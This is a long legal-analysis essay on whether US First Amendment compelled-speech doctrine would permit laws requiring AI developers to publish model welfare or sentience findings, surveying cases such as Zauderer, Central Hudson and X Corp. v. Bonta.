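# Compelled speech challenges to mandated AI sentience disclosures

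## What would a law on AI welfare disclosure make developers say, and why is that a free speech question?

In United States constitutional law, compelled speech is speech that the government requires a person or company to make. The First Amendment limits the government's power to require it, and companies often rely on that limit in court when they object to publishing information about their products. AI developers have started to do the same. In an early case described in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

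A similar dispute could arise over AI sentience. Some researchers and advocates think that AI systems may be, or may soon become, sentient, meaning capable of felt experience such as pain or pleasure. They want developers to investigate the possibility, and one developer already publishes what it finds. If a legislature required developers to publish their findings, a developer could refuse and sue. Its chances of winning would depend heavily on what the law made it say.

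### What a welfare assessment contains

A welfare assessment is a developer's tests and reasoning about whether a model has interests and how it fares. Anthropic includes one in its system cards, the long technical reports released with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, has a 27-page assessment that starts from two questions. If the model has any form of experience, is that experience going well? And if it has preferences that matter morally, do people respect them?

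Much of the evidence comes from what the model writes when prompted. Another Claude model interviewed Mythos 5.1 using 41 opening questions about its circumstances, including consciousness, autonomy and the retirement of old models, with about 25 interviews for each question. When a question concerned something potentially bad for the model, the interviewer asked for a rating from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). The ratings averaged 4.41, slightly above neutral. To test how easily the ratings moved, Anthropic had some interviewers lead the model towards positive answers and others towards negative ones. The two sets of ratings differed by an average of 0.69 points. Other tests had the model choose between helpfulness and a "welfare intervention", such as being told about harmful mistakes it had made. Mythos 5.1 chose the intervention in 25% of cases, compared with 41% for Claude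 Opus 5. Anthropic also looked for expressions of distress during training and for negative affect in ordinary use, and traced the negative affect almost entirely to failed tasks.

Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has morally relevant experiences or interests, and it does not claim that these numbers show whether the model feels anything. In the interviews, 93.9% of the model's responses included the caveat that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic adds that the model's character, tone, awareness of being tested and welfare could each affect the results, and that it does not yet know how to separate them. The card therefore contains a record of procedure, a set of measurements and a guarded judgment about what the measurements mean, and a law could require any one of these without the others.

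Welfare assessments have become routine at Anthropic. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, included findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. The card for Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, also has a welfare assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these cards at length, found few surprises in it, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, from April 2026, that Anthropic was the only leading lab trying to address model welfare at all, and complained again in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* that the others take it much less seriously.

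Some people in the industry think work on AI welfare is a mistake. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, asserts in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He argues that a system trained to believe it may be conscious could be impossible to control. Such disagreement affects who would be likely to sue. Anthropic already publishes most of what a disclosure law might require, so the most likely plaintiff is a developer that publishes nothing on the subject and may object to the law's premise.

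### Proposals, and the laws that exist

No known US bill or statute, federal or state, would require a developer to publish findings about AI welfare. The best-known recommendations are for voluntary steps by companies. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) urges developers to acknowledge that AI welfare is an important and difficult issue, start assessing their systems for evidence of consciousness and robust agency, and prepare policies for treating those systems with appropriate moral concern. The nearest thing to a legislative campaign comes from SAPAN, an advocacy group. Its executive director, Tony Rost, says its work includes drafting model legislation on AI welfare and rating governments on their readiness.

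State legislatures have mostly gone the other way. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), also by Rost, counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted such laws, and Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which is more recent, counts 12 states with such bills since 2022. The Missouri House's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law.

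Declarations like Missouri's settle how the state itself will treat AI systems but do not order developers to say anything, so they raise no compelled speech problem on their own. They do show that a legislature interested in machine sentience might want the public to hear that AI systems are not sentient. A disclosure law could require developers to say that as easily as it could require them to warn that AI systems might suffer.

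The existing laws closest to a welfare disclosure mandate concern safety. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the models that take the most computing power. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements. A legislature that wanted developers to disclose welfare findings could add them to the list of things a transparency report must contain.

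### Four duties a legislature could write

What the law required developers to disclose would matter a great deal. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to draft disclosure laws that elicit facts rather than judgments, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. Four sample clauses, invented rather than taken from any bill, range from requiring bare facts to requiring the government's own words.

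A *process disclosure* requires the developer to say whether it did an assessment, who did it and by what method:

> *Invented text:* "A developer shall state, for each model it releases, whether it conducted a welfare assessment of the model and, if so, who conducted it and what methods they used."

Anthropic could comply by copying a few paragraphs from its card that describe the 41 questions, the interviewer model, and the role of any outside group. A developer that had done no assessment could comply with a one-word answer, though it might dislike the implication that it should have done an assessment.

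A *results disclosure* requires publication of what the tests measured:

> *Invented text:* "A developer that conducts a welfare assessment shall publish the results of each test, including any measurements of the model's self-reports, preferences and expressed distress."

Under this clause, Anthropic would have to report the 4.41 average and the 25% figure, but not how it interprets them. The clause applies only to developers that run tests, so a company could avoid disclosure by stopping its tests. A legislature could close that gap by making the tests compulsory, but it would then have to decide which tests count. A developer such as the one Suleyman's essay describes would also have to produce data on a question it considers already answered.

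A *conclusion disclosure* goes further and requires a judgment or a probability about the model's sentience or welfare, together with what follows from it:

An invented example of such a law reads, "A developer shall publish its best estimate of the probability that the model is sentient, the reasons for that estimate, and any measures it will take as a result."

Even Anthropic would have to say more under this clause than it does in the Mythos 5.1 card, whose overview reports deep uncertainty and gives no probability. Such probabilities exist, but they come from the models. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5's estimate of its own chance of being a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally) fell to between 15% and 35% once it had access to the draft system card and internal documents. Because the estimate changes with what the model reads, it is a measurement of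 the model's output. A developer could publish it under a results duty without endorsing it, but the conclusion duty would require the developer's own estimate.

A *scripted statement* requires the developer to publish words that the government has written:

> *Invented text:* "A developer shall display the following notice wherever it offers the model to the public: 'Scientists have not ruled out that this AI system can suffer.'"

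The developer makes no judgment of its own here because the legislature has already made one. A legislature that shares Missouri's view could keep the clause but change the notice to say that the system has no feelings. Either version would require a company that disagrees with the notice to put it next to its own product.

### Why the First Amendment applies

A reporting requirement can raise a free speech question even though it doesn't stop a developer from speaking, because US courts have long treated an order to speak as related to an order to be silent. *The Law of Compelled Speech*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, traces the idea to 1894, when Georgia's Supreme Court struck down a law that made employers give dismissed workers a letter explaining why they had lost their jobs. It was the first state statute struck down on free speech grounds, and it compelled businesses to explain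 their own conduct.

The US Supreme Court adopted the principle in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). West Virginia required schoolchildren to salute the flag and recite a pledge of allegiance, and Jehovah's Witnesses objected on religious grounds. The Court ruled for the families, reasoning that the government needs even more urgent grounds to command an affirmation than to command silence. The Court applied the principle to a much smaller imposition in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977). New Hampshire stamped its motto, "Live Free or Die", on licence plates and punished a driver who covered it up. Drivers did not have to recite anything or profess any belief, but the Court held that the state could not make a person use private property to display its ideological message.

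A welfare report is more like an annual report than a pledge, so the most important case for developers is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988). North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what percentage of the previous year's collections had reached the charities. That percentage was a checkable fact, but the Court rejected the state's argument that compelled facts deserve more tolerance than compelled opinions, because either one takes control of the message away from the speaker. After *Riley*, a developer can invoke the First Amendment without proving that a welfare finding is an opinion. The distinction between fact and opinion matters later, when a court decides how leniently to review the disclosure requirement.

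Companies hold these rights too. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court protected corporate spending on a ballot question. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission of California* (1986), it held that companies also have the right not to speak, and struck down a state regulator's order that a utility include an opposing group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. The speech in a welfare disclosure case would likewise be the company's. A court could decide a suit over a mandatory report without resolving whether a chatbot's output counts as anyone's speech.

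Not every required report is constitutionally suspect. The government already requires tax returns, census answers and ingredient lists. *The Law of Compelled Speech* tries to sort the cases by whether a compelled statement alters something the speaker is already saying or stands alone. Forcing facts into a newspaper or a fundraiser's pitch alters the speaker's message and is generally unconstitutional. Requiring someone to disclose facts separately "may well be largely permissible". On that reading, a separate welfare report would be legally safer than a compulsory passage in the system card, where the developer has chosen what to discuss and in what order.

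The distinction may not help a state much. The essay notes that in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court treated everything visitors read or heard at a pregnancy counselling clinic as a single body of speech, which a waiting-room notice could alter. A lawyer could describe everything a developer publishes about a model in the same way. Sokhansanj and Arnold also report that in the federal Ninth Circuit, which includes California, courts start by applying the strictest level of review to a law requiring direct public disclosure, unless the required speech is commercial.

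### Commercial speech and the three levels of review

Commercial speech, such as advertising, proposes or informs a commercial transaction, and it receives less protection than other speech. Beyond advertising, courts often ask whether the speech promotes a product or has an economic motive, and they disagree about how broad the category is. A welfare report is a borderline case. The developer sells the model, and some customers might prefer a developer that investigates model welfare. But a finding about distress expressed during training does little to help a buyer judge how well the model will write code.

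The test a court applies depends largely on how the speech is classified. The table follows Sokhansanj and Arnold's outline, with the two easier tests named after the Supreme Court cases that created them.

| Level of review | Where it applies | What the law must satisfy | How laws usually fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The default for laws that dictate what a speaker says | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest | They rarely survive |
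| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | They can survive |
| *Zauderer* test | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without undue burden | Most survive |

The same clause's chances of surviving a challenge can therefore vary widely, depending on whether a court first classifies the speech as commercial and, if so, whether it considers the speech factual and uncontroversial enough for *Zauderer* to apply. Experts' disagreement about machine sentience bears directly on the second question.

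### What an early ruling decides

Most rulings on modern disclosure laws came early in a lawsuit, often before the state had enforced anything. A company facing a new reporting duty usually sues before it is fined. It brings a facial challenge, a claim that the law as a whole is invalid. In the alternative, an as-applied challenge, the court decides only whether the law is valid for that plaintiff on those facts.

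Facial challenges are supposed to be hard to win. In free speech cases, the challenger must show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two disputes over state regulation of social media back to the lower courts because those courts had not considered the full range of situations the laws covered.

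The outcome of a free speech challenge to a welfare disclosure law would depend heavily on whom the law covered. If it covered both a company selling chatbot subscriptions and a university laboratory giving away a research model, the state could plausibly call the company's report commercial speech but would struggle to say the same of the laboratory's. Limiting the law to large commercial developers would help the state only if the reporting requirement itself were sound. It would deprive a challenger of the laboratory example, but it would also make the covered cases more alike, so a defect in the requirement would be a defect in nearly all of its applications.

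The plaintiff usually also asks for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the law while the suit goes on. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it and that the order serves the public interest. In speech cases the first factor matters most, because the Supreme Court has treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable harm, and judges see little public benefit in enforcing a law that is probably unconstitutional. The judge has to predict who will win, usually from the statute's text and a few documents.

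The training data case shows that such a forecast can be provisional. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's law, finding it too early to tell whether the required summaries went further than necessary. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that Bernal also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on the First Amendment. The law stayed in force while xAI appealed. If Bernal had forecast that xAI would probably win, the state might have waited years to collect its first report.

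## When may the government require a business to publish facts?

A state defending a welfare disclosure law would want the court to use the *Zauderer* test, because courts uphold most of the requirements they review under it. But the court might not apply it. The Supreme Court created the test in a case about a lawyer who had left information out of a newspaper advertisement, and judges still disagree about how far it extends beyond that situation.

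### The lawyer's advertisement

In the spring of 1982 Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, advertised in 36 newspapers for clients who had been injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. It drew more than 200 inquiries, and Zauderer filed suits for 106 of the women. The promise was true, but the advertisement did not mention that a client who lost could still owe litigation costs, which are separate from the lawyer's fee. Ohio's supreme court publicly reprimanded Zauderer, partly for that omission.

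In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the parts of the reprimand that punished Zauderer for printing a drawing of the device and for offering legal advice, but upheld the part about disclosing costs. It reasoned that Ohio's disclosure rule did not stop him from telling the public anything and only required him to say somewhat more. The First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because consumers benefit from the information in it, so the Court called Zauderer's interest in withholding factual information "minimal". It distinguished *Barnette* and *Wooley* as cases about politics, religion and other matters of opinion.

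The Court held that an advertiser's rights are adequately protected if a disclosure requirement is "reasonably related to the State's interest in preventing deception of consumers". It added that an unjustified or unduly burdensome requirement might still violate the First Amendment. The Court did not require Ohio to survey the public, because laypeople obviously confuse "fees" with "costs".

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the *Zauderer* test again in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz, P. A. v. United States* (2010). A federal statute required firms that offer bankruptcy help to consumers to identify themselves in advertisements as debt relief agencies. A law firm objected that the label was confusing and that the government had no evidence that the firm's own advertisements were misleading. The Court rejected both arguments. It noted that Congress had heard evidence of a pattern of advertisements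 that promised debt relief without mentioning its costs, and it concluded that the firm's complaint about the label amounted to a preference for calling itself something else. The Court used *Zauderer* because the statute targeted misleading commercial speech and because it required disclosure instead of limiting what firms could say. Lower courts disagree about whether both conditions must be met for *Zauderer* to apply.

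Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in *Milavetz* but doubted that compelling commercial speech is any less serious than suppressing it, and said he would be willing to re-examine *Zauderer*. He also pointed out that Ohio had not dictated the exact words of Zauderer's disclosure. A state defending a scripted statement about AI suffering could expect challengers to raise that distinction.

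### What a court checks

Two decisions by enlarged panels of federal appeals courts show how judges apply the test. In *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014), Judge Williams's opinion for the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule requiring meat labels such as "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States". In *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019), Judge Graber's opinion for the Ninth Circuit blocked a city ordinance that required many posters and billboards advertising sugary drinks to warn that such drinks contribute to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay.

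**Commercial speech about the product.** The required statement must concern what the business sells. Williams treated that link as a logical part of the test but did not define its exact scope. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, then on the D.C. Circuit and now on the Supreme Court, said that a required notice on all food packages that smoking causes cancer, for example, would fail. In August 2026 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, struck down a city law that made food delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. According to The Daily Record's *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional, appeals court rules* (2026), the court objected that the apps had to disclose information about customers, not just about their own services.

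A welfare finding concerns the model the developer sells, which helps the state. Judge Sandra Ikuta, who agreed with the result in *American Beverage* but not with most of the reasoning, would still object, because she reads the Supreme Court's cases to cover only commercial advertising and facts about the terms on which a service is available. A separate welfare report isn't an advertisement, and distress expressed during training isn't one of those terms.

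**Purely factual.** All eleven judges in the San Francisco case agreed that the court should block the warning, but Morgan Christen and Sidney Thomas would have blocked it because it was inaccurate. "Diabetes" includes type 1 diabetes, and the city had no evidence linking that disease to sugary drinks. The city replied that readers would understand the warning to mean type 2. Christen answered that a public health message reaches people with little medical knowledge, so a court must read it literally. An AI welfare law could fail in the same way if it made a developer report that a model "was distressed" when the tests had measured only expressions of distress in the model's output.

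**Uncontroversial.** The Supreme Court has not defined this word, but it held in *NIFLA* that a notice about abortion did not qualify. Williams distinguished disputes over a statement's accuracy from messages that are controversial for some other reason, and found neither problem with country-of-origin labels. A statement about machine sentience could be both disputed as inaccurate and controversial for other reasons.

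**The requirement must be reasonably related to a state interest.** The government in *American Meat Institute* could point to labelling laws going back to 1890, to shoppers' interest in where their food came from, and to the usefulness of that information during a disease outbreak. It also had surveys in which 71% to 73% of consumers said they would pay for the information, although its own agency warned that people overstate what they would pay. Williams found these interests substantial when combined and did not decide whether a weaker interest would be enough. Kavanaugh added that consumer curiosity alone would not be. He quoted a Second Circuit warning that states could otherwise demand endless facts about how manufacturers make their products. What a model writes during training is a fact about how a developer makes its product, so a state would need a better reason to require its disclosure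 than some customers' curiosity.

**The requirement must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.** San Francisco lost on this element. Its warning had to fill at least 20% of each advertisement. The city's expert concluded that a study supported this design, but the similar warning in that study filled only 10%. The majority thought this evidence suggested that a smaller warning would achieve the city's goals. The city had the burden of proof and had not shown that the larger warning would leave advertisers room for their own message. The majority did not say that a 10% warning would be lawful.

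The decision is in some tension with *Zauderer*, where the Court declined to strike down disclosure requirements merely because someone could imagine another way to achieve the same purpose. The evidence may explain the difference, since San Francisco's own expert supplied the less burdensome alternative. Developers could make a similar argument against a permanent notice beside every chat window if the state's research showed that a notice at sign-up worked as well. A separate report would take no space from a developer's advertising. Its main burden would be the work of testing, and these decisions offer little guidance on expense that doesn't discourage speech.

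### What changes under *Central Hudson*

If *Zauderer* does not apply but the speech is commercial, courts generally apply the test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission of New York* (1980). The law must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. In practice, the last requirement calls for a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose, and the government need not choose the least restrictive option.

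Zauderer's advertisement shows the difference between banning speech and requiring disclosure. The Court applied the stricter standard to Ohio's ban on illustrations, and Ohio lost because it had no evidence that drawings in lawyers' advertisements mislead people or that it couldn't deal with misleading ones case by case. But the Court needed only common sense to conclude that the advertisement could mislead clients by not telling them they might owe costs if they lost.

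Under *Central Hudson*, a state defending a mandatory welfare report would have to show what publication accomplishes. It might have to show that people would read the reports, or that developers would change how they train models because of them. Under *Zauderer*, the state could largely skip that step. Williams reasoned that when the government aims to inform consumers about a product, and that aim is important enough, requiring the business to publish the facts plainly advances that aim.

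Gaps in a law's coverage also pose a greater legal risk under intermediate scrutiny. Under *Zauderer*, a government may address a problem piecemeal. When Ikuta applied intermediate scrutiny to the San Francisco warning, she faulted the city for covering posters and billboards but not digital advertisements, and for not using a less intrusive notice or its own public health campaign. A welfare law limited to the largest developers would face a similar objection about coverage, and a state able to fund and publish its own research would have to explain why developers must do so instead.

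Texas passed a law requiring food containing any of 44 ingredients to carry a warning that authorities in Australia, Canada, the European Union or the United Kingdom do not recommend the ingredient for human consumption. A federal court blocked the law in February 2026. Mondaq's *Consumer-Packaged Goods Companies Gain Ground Against State Labeling Mandates* reports that the court applied strict scrutiny because Texas had dictated the warning word for word. The court found that the law would also fail intermediate scrutiny, because many of the ingredients are legal in some or all of the places the warning names, so the warning did little to advance the state's interest in health.

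Texas appealed and asked for review under *Zauderer*. In *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Appellees and Affirmance*, Andrews and Morgan (2026) oppose that request on behalf of a law firm that campaigns for free enterprise. They argue that Texas could run its own education campaign, tax the ingredients or ban them without making companies speak. Such alternatives matter much more under *Central Hudson* than under *Zauderer*.

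A disclosure requirement can still survive intermediate scrutiny. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied that test to California's requirement that large companies report their direct emissions, and let the requirement stand for now, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). A requirement that fails *Zauderer* may even pass *Central Hudson*. Graber assumed that a warning that fails *Zauderer*, the easier test, must also fail *Central Hudson*. Ikuta disagreed, giving the example of a rule requiring pictures of dying cancer patients on cigarette packets. A court might decide that the pictures are not "purely factual" and still uphold the rule, because the government can prove that it has a substantial interest in reducing smoking and that the pictures serve that interest.

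Ikuta's point could matter for a conclusion disclosure, which asks a developer for a judgment. A state might concede that a probability of sentience is not purely factual and defend the requirement with evidence instead, but it would first have to persuade the court that the judgment is commercial speech. That could be difficult. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld a social media disclosure law partly because it did not ask platforms for their opinions, which would not have counted as commercial speech, according to Mondaq's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York’s Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law* (2026).

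### Does *Zauderer* reach beyond deception?

The government can clearly rely on *Zauderer* when it requires a business to correct a misleading advertisement. Whether it can also do so when a requirement has another purpose, such as protecting health or informing buyers, is disputed.

The D.C. Circuit took the broad view in *American Meat Institute*. The meat companies argued that *Zauderer* did not apply because they had not misled anyone. Williams conceded that the Supreme Court had stated its holding in terms of deception, but thought the Court might have been describing the case in front of it. He read its reasoning more broadly: if a seller has only a minimal interest in withholding a fact about its product, that interest does not grow when the government's purpose changes. He also noted that businesses have long had to disclose ingredients, fibre content and washing instructions with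 little challenge, and that few of those rules respond to a misleading advertisement.

The city of Berkeley required shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, argued for the city that the Supreme Court's cases on compelled commercial speech protect the consumer who receives the information, not the company that has to provide it (Reuters, *When the government can make businesses talk*). The Ninth Circuit sided with Berkeley in 2017. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside for reconsideration after *NIFLA*, but the Ninth Circuit reaffirmed its reasoning in *American Beverage*.

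Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented from that part of the San Francisco decision and would confine *Zauderer* to false, deceptive or misleading speech. The wording of the holding supports her, and so does *Milavetz*, where the Court called the fight against inherently misleading advertisements an essential feature of the *Zauderer* rule. Nguyen also argues that an advertisement can be accurate without being complete. The Court presumed in *Central Hudson* that some accurate information is better than none, so an advertiser who has told the truth keeps the stronger protection even if the government wants to add something. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) adds that governments have always had the power to fight fraud, and that this power explains why the Court relaxed its usual demands.

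Judge Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting in the meat case, thought the broad view made the test circular, because if the government's goal is to give people certain information, ordering a company to provide it always achieves that goal. The objection has some force, but Williams's version of the test avoids the worst of the circularity by requiring the government to have an adequate reason for wanting consumers informed. This requirement protects companies less if judges readily accept the government's reason.

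Kavanaugh differed from both Williams and Brown. He read *Zauderer* as an application of *Central Hudson*, so the government must always have a substantial interest but need not point to deception. On his reading, the requirements that a disclosure be factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome define a reasonable fit when the government compels commercial speech. Kavanaugh looked to history to decide which interests are substantial, and accepted the meat labels because Congress had long tried to help American farmers compete with foreign ones. Justice William Brennan had argued similarly in a partial dissent in *Zauderer* that disclosure rules must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than reasonably necessary.

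Judge Judith Rogers objected that this merges two tests the Supreme Court had kept apart. Zauderer had asked the Court to make Ohio prove that its rule directly advanced its interest, and the Court refused. She warned that blurring the tests would cause confusion in cases that depend on the government's evidence or on how well a requirement fits its purpose. A welfare disclosure case could easily depend on either. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed with Kavanaugh only in part, remarking that one "could think of" *Zauderer* largely as an application of *Central Hudson*.

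The broad view prevails in the most prominent appeals court decisions on the question. Williams cited decisions from the First and Second Circuits, and Graber added the Sixth. Lawfare's *Social Media Transparency Rules, Zauderer Standard Head to Supreme Court* describes how the Eleventh Circuit applied *Zauderer* to social media transparency rules in 2022. The Supreme Court later vacated that judgment in *Moody*. The Fifth Circuit, which will hear the Texas food case, applied the test to cigarette warnings in 2024. Andrews and Morgan call that decision a misreading and ask the court not to extend it. The deception-only view appears mainly in separate opinions and advocacy, and the Washington Legal Foundation acknowledges that many circuits have rejected it.

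Developers would still have reason to press the narrower readings. The Supreme Court has upheld disclosure requirements under *Zauderer* only where the government was fighting deception, and in *NIFLA* it applied the test without deciding whether the test governed. Two current justices, Thomas and Kavanaugh, have each written in favour of a more demanding approach. The Court may soon take up the related question of how strictly to review a government reporting requirement, which is raised by the petition in *PhRMA v. O'Day* (SCOTUSblog, 2026). In June 2026 it invited the executive branch's views on the case, and Morgan (2026) cites an estimate that the Court eventually hears about 70% to 75% of cases in which it makes such a request.

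### A report that corrects no advertisement

Most welfare reports would not correct any deception. A developer can sell a coding model without telling customers anything about whether it has feelings. If *Zauderer* covers only the correction of misleading advertisements, a law requiring that developer to publish welfare findings would face at least intermediate scrutiny.

A developer that advertises on the subject is in a different position. Suppose a company markets a companion chatbot as truly loving its users, or sells a model as "just software, with no feelings", after concluding in an unpublished assessment that it doesn't know whether the model has feelings. The state could not prove either advertisement false, because nobody has settled whether such systems are sentient, but it might not have to. Zauderer's promise about fees was true, and Ohio could still require him to disclose the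 missing fact about costs. A state could similarly argue that an advertisement misleads customers when it expresses certainty and omits the company's doubts. If a company advertised its models as well treated, a process or results disclosure would let customers check the claim.

A law built on this argument would cover only developers that make such claims, and a company could escape it by dropping the slogan. The law might never reach the most likely challenger, a developer that publishes nothing about welfare. Not every public statement would count as advertising, either. Suleyman's essay against model welfare is about AI systems in general, and a court would probably hesitate to treat it as a sales pitch for a particular product.

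On the broad view, a required disclosure doesn't have to correct an advertisement. Courts then consider whether the findings are factual and uncontroversial and whether the state has a good enough reason to require them. New York and California are both in circuits that take this view, but even there a state could not count on the lenient test for a stand-alone report. The Ninth Circuit applied intermediate and strict scrutiny to California's emissions reports, and Judge Bernal was reluctant to apply *Zauderer* to the training data summaries in xAI's case.

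## What have courts said about laws that make online platforms report on themselves?

Several states have tried to make social media companies report on how they moderate what users post. The lawsuits over those reports are a useful guide to how judges might treat a mandatory welfare report, because they too involve a technology company that must report on its own practices even though it has no misleading advertisement to correct. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) held for the Ninth Circuit that the main part of California's law was probably unconstitutional, but two years later a federal judge in New York upheld a nearly identical law.

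### California's moderation reports

California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, required social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to post their terms of service and send the state attorney general a report twice a year. Companies had to report whether their terms defined each of five categories, and supply any definitions: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. Legislators later added a sixth category, the distribution of controlled substances.

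The company also had to describe any policies on those categories and give statistics on the posts it had flagged under each one, including how many it removed, how often users viewed or shared them, and how many of its decisions it reversed on appeal. It had to break the figures down by type of post and by who or what had flagged it. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who has filed briefs against such laws, counted at least 161 separate disclosures, excluding the sixth category. A company that left out required information could face a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

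X Corp., the owner of X, sued in September 2023 and asked for a preliminary injunction, which Judge William Shubb denied. He conceded that the reports did not fit the usual definition of commercial speech, since they weren't advertisements and companies had no particular economic reason to produce them. He applied *Zauderer* anyway, because the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits had done so in cases about Texas and Florida laws.

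Under that test, Shubb found little wrong with AB 587. He reasoned that a company only had to identify its existing policies, which was a matter of fact, and that a connection to a controversial issue did not make the report itself controversial. The law also did not force anyone to adopt the state's categories. He added that the *Zauderer* test covers burdens on speech as well as the cost of compliance. He thought the state had a substantial interest in helping people decide where to read and share news.

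A state could defend a welfare disclosure law with almost the same argument, that developers need only report the assessments they have done and that a dispute over machine sentience does not make the existence of a test controversial.

### Why the Ninth Circuit disagreed

On appeal, X challenged the reporting requirement but not the duty to post terms of service. Smith focused on the provisions tied to the listed categories, and let X challenge them on their face because they raised the same problem for every company. Even a platform that had never defined hate speech would have to reveal that it had chosen not to define it.

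Smith then considered whether the reports were commercial speech, which is usually defined as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. The Ninth Circuit had sometimes also applied the label to individual sales solicitations, contract negotiations and product warnings in shops, but those all communicate the terms of an actual or potential deal. Smith reasoned that in a moderation report, a company also conveys a view about the terms, because it reveals whether it believes it should define and prohibit certain kinds of speech.

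In close cases, courts decide whether speech is commercial using three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983), a Supreme Court case about a condom manufacturer's mailed pamphlets. The factors are whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. Meeting all three is strong evidence that speech is commercial, but none is essential. Smith found that the moderation reports failed at least two, since they were not advertisements and the companies had no economic motive for what they reported.

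A stand-alone welfare report would probably do little better. It would refer to a particular product, but it would not be an advertisement, and the developer most likely to sue is one that sees no benefit in publishing it. The state could cite Anthropic's voluntary reports as evidence that some developers do see a benefit, but those reports would be weak evidence about the motives of a competitor that publishes only because the law requires it.

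California argued that AB 587 was merely a transparency measure. Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He accepted that a platform's terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech, but thought its opinions about those policies and reasons for them were different. The reports could reveal, for example, whether a company considered posts about election fraud to be misinformation. In his view, writing that belief into a policy did not make it commercial speech. Otherwise, he warned, almost any disclosure a business had to make about its activities would get the weaker protection, however political it was.

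Smith also rejected the idea that speech becomes commercial whenever it might affect a customer's choice. Some users would want to know the political affiliations of a platform's managers, because they might worry that the managers' politics had skewed what they saw, but Smith thought a law requiring that disclosure would clearly compel more than commercial speech. His example weakens a state's defense of welfare reports on the ground that some customers would avoid a model that might be suffering. In the Ninth Circuit, the state would need a closer connection between the findings and the sale.

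Goldman agrees with the result but thinks this part of the reasoning is vulnerable. Any corporate disclosure can have economic effects if customers use it when deciding whether to buy, and he sees the Supreme Court moving towards treating all compelled corporate speech as commercial. He would have relied instead on the objection that a platform that must answer the state's questions about hate speech will feel pressure to change what it allows. That argument would be less useful to an AI developer, because a welfare report has no direct bearing on what users may post. A developer would therefore depend more on the commercial speech reasoning that Goldman considers vulnerable.

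### What California could have required instead

Smith applied strict scrutiny because he had decided that the reports were not commercial speech. California did not argue that the law could survive it, but Smith still explained why the law was not narrowly tailored to the state's goal of informing consumers. He said California could have required platforms to disclose whether they moderated certain categories without having to define them, or to publish a sample of the posts they had removed without explaining why.

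Smith declined to say whether either alternative would be constitutional, and Goldman objects that an unconstitutional option doesn't count as an alternative. The examples still give a legislature some idea of what the court considered less intrusive. A developer could similarly say whether it had assessed a model's welfare, or publish a sample of interview transcripts without interpreting them.

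The court left several parts of AB 587 undecided, including the duties to give the attorney general the current terms of service, describe how automated systems enforce them, and explain how the company responds to users' complaints. None of these duties mentions a controversial category, and Smith acknowledged that the Texas and Florida decisions might be relevant to them. The duty to post terms of service publicly was not before the court.

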